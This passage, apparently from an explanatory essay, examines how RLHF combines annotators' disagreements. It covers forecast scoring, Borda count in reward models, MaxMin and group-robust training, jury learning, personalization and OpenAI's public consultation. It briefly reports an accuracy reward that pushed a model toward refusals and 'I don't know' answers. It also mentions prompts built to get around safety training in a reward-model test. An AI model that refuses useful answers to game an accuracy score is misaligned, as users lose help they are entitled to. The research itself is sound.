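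Field trials can follow users for longer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of a well-being chatbot with American college students. A developer could randomly assign users to get either a cautious plan or a refusal with a safer alternative, and later ask both groups what they did. The trial would need about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1% at the usual significance level. It would also need an ethical review, since it may be wrong to give some users a plan that the developer suspects is dangerous.

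Running a trial for every preference pair would be far too much work, so trials should test general claims that many pairs depend on. One such claim is that people who are refused information find it elsewhere. This claim affects the forecasts for requests about crash diets, drug doses and many other topics, and one good trial could correct all of them at least roughly.

Developers can also use trials to score annotators' forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose annotator 1 gives each user a 10% chance of following the plan dangerously, annotator 3 gives 30%, and 10 of 100 users do so. Annotator 1's average score is 0.09 and annotator 3's is 0.13, where lower is better. Annotators get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, so exaggerating a forecast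 to support a vote would worsen their expected score. A developer could then give annotator 1's forecasts more weight on similar questions, while still counting both annotators' values equally.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposes a form of government along these lines, with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on its level with and without a proposed policy. The policy would become law if market prices clearly implied that it would raise welfare. Organizers would refund bets on the option not taken. Hanson prefers markets to appointed experts because experts in power might serve themselves, and would soon stop being the people who know most. In a market, those who know little lose money and eventually stop betting.

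For a chatbot, a representative panel could define the measure, including how much harm counts against freedom. Forecasters would then bet on how users would score on it if the model provided diet plans, and how they would score if it declined. This is easier than governing a country because a developer can try both policies at once on random groups of users, so no bets have to be called off. Random assignment also avoids a weakness of Hanson's conditional bets. If a developer provided plans only when its internal tests looked reassuring, people betting on that option would expect good results partly because the tests had gone well.

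But a market predicts only what the panel chooses to measure. Whoever decides which harms to count therefore has power over the result, just as whoever chooses the annotators' questions does.

Many effects are also too slow or too hidden for any of these methods to measure. An eating disorder may take years to develop, by which time the model will be obsolete, and nobody can tell whether one conversation caused it. Developers can track early signs, such as skipped meals after a month, but they then also rely on a belief about how well those signs predict the illness. If they have no basis for that belief, they can use a range of estimates, as with the panel of dietitians. If the choice between responses changes within that range, averaging annotators' forecasts won't settle it, because the forecasts are still only guesses.

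### Putting a corrected belief into the training data

Suppose the developer now has good evidence that annotator 1 was right about both the diet and its users. The dataset still contains one vote for response A and three for B, and two of those three came from mistaken beliefs. The developer can correct this in several ways, which train the model differently.

| What the developer does | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted score gap |
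|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 1.1 in favor of B |
| Halves the weight of the mistaken votes | 1 | 2 | 0.7 in favor of B |
| Removes the mistaken votes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks everyone again with the correct facts | 3 | 1 | 1.1 in favor of A |

Reweighting the votes is the simplest method, since it needs no new answers. But even giving the mistaken votes no weight leaves the two responses tied, while three of the four annotators would choose A if they knew the facts. Ignoring the votes of annotators 2 and 3 discards their values along with their mistakes. Reweighting is therefore better suited to careless votes, which contain no information about what the annotator wants.

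Relabeling preserves annotators' values as long as they give the new labels themselves. A developer could instead infer each person's vote from the weight they say they put on harm, but would then be training on votes that nobody cast. Relabeling can also mislead a reward model that is shown only the text of the pair. The model may learn that people like crash diet plans in general, when annotators approved this one because evidence showed it was fairly safe. Including the evidence in the prompt would help, as would adding a similar pair with a dangerous plan, where annotators prefer a refusal.

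A third option is to keep the facts out of the preference labels and score them separately, in line with Adelman's advice. For the crash diet, the combined score for A over B would be

0.5 − (weight on harm) × (extra chance of harm, from evidence)

With a weight of 20 and annotator 1's estimates, A is ahead by 0.3 points. If a new study raises the estimated chance that the plan is dangerous from 20% to 80%, A falls behind by 0.3 points. The developer can make this update by changing one number, without asking anybody to vote again. A separate score can also apply to responses that no annotator has seen, because the checker runs on each one.

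Developers have already tested a separate reward for accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a checker found no conflict between its response and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. This reduced false claims in long answers by 39.3%, with little effect on other skills. Training on preference pairs in which the more accurate response was marked as preferred reduced false claims much less. The comparison is imperfect because the preference pairs were fixed in advance, while the separate reward kept scoring the model's latest responses. A reward with partial credit also improved accuracy, but it made the answers noticeably worse in other ways. *KnowRL* (2025) similarly adds a factuality score to separate scores for format and for getting the final answer right.

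An accuracy score favors refusing over helping, though. A refusal makes few claims, so it can hardly contradict anything, and response B would nearly always get full marks. In the experiment with the all-or-nothing reward, a penalty for moving too far from the original model helped keep long answers informative, but the model said "I don't know" more often in answer to short questions. Checking claims can't settle how much accuracy should count against usefulness, because that is a question about ends.

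A developer who uses separate scores can also count the same fact twice. If annotators voted for B because they thought the diet was dangerous, their votes already include a penalty for danger, and an outcome score would add another. The developer can avoid this by collecting the preference labels under shared assumptions, as in the last row of the questionnaire about the crash diet, and using the outcome score to bring in the real figures.

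## How should disagreements over ends be handled in training?

Some disagreements remain even when annotators have better information. Suppose a user asks for a eulogy for a father who drank heavily. Response X leaves out the drinking, response Y mentions it in one gentle sentence, and response Z describes it frankly. All the annotators agree about what happened and how the mourners would react, but 60% care most about comforting the family and 40% about honesty.

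| Response | Value to group 1 (60%) | Value to group 2 (40%) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (silent) | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Y (gentle) | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Z (frank) | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |

A majority vote picks X. A rule that maximizes either the average value or the value to the worst-off group picks Y. A model could also answer at random in proportion to people's first choices, giving X 60% of the time and Z 40%. Both groups would be better off if the model always gave Y, because the random answers would give group 1 an average of 6 points and group 2 an average of 4.

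No further fact about eulogies would show which rule is right. Pooled training applies a rule anyway, usually without the developer having chosen it.

### The voting rule inside pooled training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't see. In the eulogy example, it is the group an annotator belongs to. They prove that pooled training then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century:

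Borda(A) = average over the other responses B of P(A preferred to B)

X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 60% of those with Z, so its Borda count is 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 60% against Z, for an average of 50%, and Z gets 40%. So the reward model gives X the highest score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a short proof that sorting responses by Bradley-Terry score is the same as sorting them by Borda count. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes as well as possible, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so it also means a higher actual share.

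The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a fixed list, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models can't set each response's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score response A below response B even if every annotator prefers A. Borda count is therefore an idealized description of pooled training.

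In the eulogy example, the fitted scores are close together, at about 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z. But the next stage of training can still make the model give X most of the time. Suppose the starting model gives each response a third of the time. The trained model gives X 43% of the time if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1, and 93% of the time if the weight is 0.1.

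Borda count also depends on which other responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a slightly clumsier copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. Y now wins 40% of its comparisons with X, 60% with Z and 100% with the copy, for an average of 67%. X still averages 60%, so Y takes the lead, although nobody's values have changed and X would still beat every rival in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among Borda's known faults. The problem is a practical one because chatbots produce many near-copies. Many developers instead reduce each pair to its majority label before training. Training then approximates a different rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins and would keep X in the lead.

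Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If group 2 pretends to like Y best, Y's count rises to 70% and Y beats X, which group 2 values at 0. Group 1 can respond by pretending to prefer Z to Y, and X wins again.

### Comparing one person's values with another's

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which counting comparisons seems clearly unfair. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of students lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it gains students 3.2 points on average, but they would vote against it four to one.

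Pooled training ranks responses by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. It can fail when some people care far more about some responses than about others, as they do about the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because different averages can produce the same votes. In the eulogy example, if group 1 valued Y at 1 instead of 7, everyone would vote as before, but Y's average would fall to 3 and X would have the highest average.

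Asking people to rate responses would help, but the ratings also need a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's values can change which option has the highest total, even though it wouldn't change that person's choices. X has the highest average if we halve group 2's values, and Z does if we triple them. So the average can favor any of the three responses, depending on how we convert group 2's points into group 1's.

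The worst-off rule also needs a common scale. Adding 10 to all of group 2's values doesn't change the order of the averages, but it makes X the best response under the worst-off rule, because both groups then value X at 10.

A common fix is to put everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 10, as in the table. This gives an annotator who barely cares about eulogies as much influence as one who has just buried a parent. Ratings also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. Group 1 could make X win on average by claiming to value Y at 5.

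Some rules need only rankings, so no one has to compare points. Alamdari and colleagues adapt one such rule, the proportional veto core, which lets a group veto a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the people. Here, each group is large enough to veto one of the three responses. Group 1 rejects Z and group 2 rejects X, which leaves Y. The result still depends on the list of options, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate response.

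### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to maximize the reward of whichever group does worst. To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats the assigning and refitting. Then, at each step of training the language model, it identifies the group that is currently worst off and improves the responses for that group.

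They tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on the ten-to-one data beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin version beat it in 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, which used only 50 prompts.

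The minority gained without a loss to the majority, which suggests that the two groups' preferences were fairly compatible. This was certainly true in a smaller experiment, where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, since a review can easily be both. Preferences are incompatible when one group wants a eulogy to mention the dead person's drinking and the other wants it left out.

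The rule's main weakness is that a tiny group can decide the result. Suppose 1% of annotators object to AI-written eulogies. They value X, Y and Z at 0 and a refusal at 10, while everyone else values a refusal at 1. The refusal wins under the worst-off rule, though 99% of annotators would much rather have Y. If the developer doesn't count the objectors as a separate group, Y wins again. Whoever defines the groups therefore has a lot of power over the outcome.

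Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, protect groups in a different sense, by minimizing the largest prediction error for any group. Their method gives more weight during training to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. On survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, it improved accuracy for the worst-predicted countries and narrowed the gap between countries.

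The model was told which country it was answering for, so it never had to find one answer for everybody. It also learned each country's most popular answer as the right one, which hides disagreements within countries. A group can also be hard to predict because its members answer carelessly, and it would then keep getting extra weight even though training cannot predict random answers. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group may lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances the two but leave open how to choose it.

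Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a related form of caution on data from Anthropic, which had told some annotators to choose the more helpful response and others to choose the more harmless one. The disagreement therefore came from the instructions rather than the annotators' values. A reward model trained on both sets preferred an unsafe response to a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. A distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response, did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it used scores near the bottom of the range. The lower scores were as accurate as the averages for judging helpfulness. This approach doesn't require identifying groups of annotators, but it also penalizes any response that a few people strongly dislike, whatever their reasons.

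### Choosing the jury

Another option is jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022), which was introduced for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example half women and half men, and the system combines the labels predicted for annotators who fit that description. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

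Suppose a jury of 12 judges the eulogies by median rating. With six jurors from each group, Y wins with a median of 6.5, while X and Z each get 5. With seven jurors from group 1 and five from group 2, X wins with a median of 10. The method makes the choice of jury explicit, which is an advantage over pooled training, but the developer still has to decide which jury is fair. If the jury is proportional to the population, group 1 wins every time. An equal jury gives each member of group 2 more influence than each member of group 1, which may be right if the topic affects group 2 more.

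The jurors are also predictions, and demographic groups are a poor guide to what people value. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on toxicity within several groups, using a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A system that puts "a conservative" on the jury could therefore get very different verdicts depending on which conservative it simulates.

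In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose that a panel of real people rank the responses to each prompt, and that an explicit voting rule combine their rankings before any reward model is trained. They also discuss how to choose the panel. The people affected could elect representatives, or developers could borrow the methods used to select citizens' assemblies.

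### Giving people different answers

Often the best way to handle a disagreement over ends is to give different groups different answers. If the model gives X to group 1 and Z to group 2, everyone gets 10 points, compared with an average of 6.6 for Y.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method that learns a policy of this kind from one comparison per user, even if users belong to several overlapping groups. They measure success by distortion, which is the average value a group's members would get from the best single policy for that group, divided by the average value they actually get. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it could under any single policy. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning,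 which looks for a single mix of responses that no other mix beats in a vote.

They also prove a guarantee for every group. With enough data, if values run from 0 to 1, distortion is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β is how reliably people choose the response they value more. The bound is about 1.08 if β is 1 and about 5 if β is 10. It seems odd that more reliable choices make the guarantee weaker. But someone who always picks their favorite, however slightly they prefer it, reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Halpern and colleagues discuss similar results and conclude that developers should collect more than one comparison from each annotator. Under fairly mild conditions, two from each are enough to tell an indifferent population from one split between two passionate camps.

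Personalized models apply this idea to individual users. According to Halpern and colleagues, these methods usually describe each user as a mixture of a few shared preference patterns and estimate that mixture from a handful of the user's choices. Personalization suits preferences about coffee or the length and tone of responses. The main risk is that a model that keeps giving people what they already like will narrow what they read and reinforce their opinions, so some researchers want to limit personalization. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems for separate groups could divide people unnecessarily, and that the systems might conflict with each other.

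A model can also present several views in one response. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that select several winners, then combining the winners into a list of typical answers. For the eulogy, this would mean offering all three drafts. A list works well when readers can choose for themselves, but it takes longer to read, and an AI agent can't take three incompatible actions at once. A list can also give one side everything it wants, since a response that offers a crash diet as one of three options still provides the crash diet.

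Asking the user is often simpler. If the chatbot asked "Should I mention his drinking?", it could give each user the eulogy they prefer. The question is worth asking if the interruption takes away less than the 3.4 points that users gain on average over Y. But a chatbot that asks about every choice would be tiresome, and some users don't know what they want until they see a draft. Abstaining is not fully neutral either. For the crash diet, declining to answer is response B, which one side already preferred.

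### Asking what is acceptable

Some disagreements may look sharper than they are because annotators have to pick one response. In the *Hidden Consensus* study, 20 Malaysians instead marked each response as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Training on a single winner would have treated the other acceptable responses as worse.

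The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of them, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. So the figure doesn't show that the extra responses expressed distinct, coherent points of view, although some of the written justifications suggest that they did. It is still useful to know that people find most answers acceptable. If everyone in the eulogy example accepts any response worth at least 6 points, Y is acceptable to all, X to 60% and Z to 40%. Asking what people accept identifies Y as the compromise without measuring how strongly anyone feels. People may set that threshold differently, though, so this doesn't entirely avoid the problem of comparing their values.

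### How the choice of rule changes a trained model

Ali and colleagues tested several of these choices by training seven small and medium-sized language models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity and other qualities, such as emotional awareness. People who saw the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

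| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, which could explain part of that method's lead. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well. Using only unanimous ratings discards most of the data. Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than the same ratings collapsed into two categories (−0.242 compared with −0.198).

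For this dataset, the choice between the rater groups compared mattered less than the way ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer as well as more inclusive. But GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, so the test relies on a single standard of toxicity, and the annotators disagreed about that standard. If one group thinks a blunt joke is toxic and another doesn't, a lower toxicity score from one judge isn't an improvement for both. The experiment shows that keeping more information helps a model learn to avoid what GPT-4o-mini scores as toxic, but not that the result is fair to people who would score it differently.

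### What OpenAI did with public disagreement

OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked responses to value-laden prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied.

The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes and adopted some. It rejected others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, because it worried about large-scale political targeting.

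In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants as a source of evidence and not as authorities, since it kept the final say. It had good reason to, because nobody had elected these people and a thousand participants can't represent everyone a chatbot serves. The exercise also had an advantage over pooled training, because outsiders can read and criticize a written rule but not a slightly higher score inside a reward model. But Coyne's warning about companies presenting their own decisions as the public's applies to any company that can reject the results. The rankings also don't show which disagreements with the Model Spec were over values.

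### What a vote shouldn't decide

Suppose a user wants help finding the new address of a former partner who moved away to avoid them. Even if 70% of annotators favored helping, that seems a poor reason for the model to help, because the former partner has the most to lose and is neither the user nor an annotator. Personalizing the model to each user's values would make things worse, since it would then help exactly those users who see nothing wrong with asking.

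Several philosophers have argued for limits of this kind. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. On that view, the crash diet for a healthy adult differs in kind from the address. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a person's rights can override what would satisfy the most preferences overall. He worried partly that people have preferences about how others should be treated, so counting all preferences equally lets prejudice count against its victims. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, also wanted to leave out preferences that come from malice or envy.

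In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron disputes the conclusion that rights should be exempt from majority vote. He points out that people disagree in good faith about which rights exist and what they cover, so somebody has to decide. Courts that overrule a legislature also settle their disagreements by majority vote, among fewer people. A developer who writes a list of rights and exempts it from voting likewise imposes one view of a contested question.

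This is a strong objection to letting a company decide alone, but it gives little support to letting annotators decide instead. Waldron defends elected legislatures, in which everyone affected has some representation. The former partner has no representation among the people paid to compare chatbot responses. Where the law already protects third parties, developers have good reason to follow it whatever annotators prefer. Otherwise, they can at least publish the limits they have set and give the people affected a way to challenge them.

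The methods above can handle many of the remaining disagreements. Personalization works best when the choice mainly affects the user, as with the length of an answer. When one policy has to apply to everyone but no one's rights are at stake, there is a good case for a compromise such as Y, because it protects the minority and the majority gives up only a little. Proportional sampling is harder to defend when such a compromise exists.

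### The cost of misreading a disagreement

This assumes that the disagreement is about ends. Suppose group 2 rejected the silent eulogy only because they expected the mourners to feel insulted by it, but good evidence shows that it comforts mourners. If group 2 knew this, they would value X at 8. If the developer treats the original disagreement as one about ends and compromises on Y, rather than correcting group 2's false belief, group 1 gets 7 points instead of 10 and group 2 gets 6 instead of 8.

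The same mistake could be dangerous with medical questions. A personalized model that treats a user's false belief about a drug as a value would keep giving that user answers that fit the belief. A model that lists several views would present the belief as one reasonable option. The worst-off rule would have the widest effect, since a small group with a mistaken fear could block useful information for everybody.

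The opposite mistake is to treat a terminal disagreement as factual. The developer then looks for the error in group 2's thinking, gives their votes less weight and trains the model to produce X. Group 2 gets 0 points, though Y would have given them 6 and lowered group 1's score by only 3. They also lose the chance to object, because the developer tells them they are misinformed when they have been outvoted. More fact-checking won't expose the mistake, since there is no false belief to find.

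Some disputes that look factual arise because the question is underspecified, not because annotators disagree about facts or ends. In an example from *Hidden Consensus*, annotators disagree about whether Malaysia became independent in 1957 or 1963. They may all know that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A developer who takes a vote, or marks one side as wrong, has missed the ambiguity. A good answer would give both dates.

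A developer who isn't sure whether group 2 has a false belief still has to choose between X and Y. X averages 9.2 points if the disagreement is factual and 6 if it is terminal, while Y averages 6.6 in both cases. To maximize the average, the developer should choose X if there is more than about a 19% chance that the disagreement is factual. But under X the worst-off group gets 8 points if the disagreement is factual and 0 if it is terminal, while under Y it gets 6 in both cases. A developer who wants to protect that group should choose X only if the chance is above 75%. So how sure a developer needs to be that people are mistaken before acting on it is partly a question about ends.
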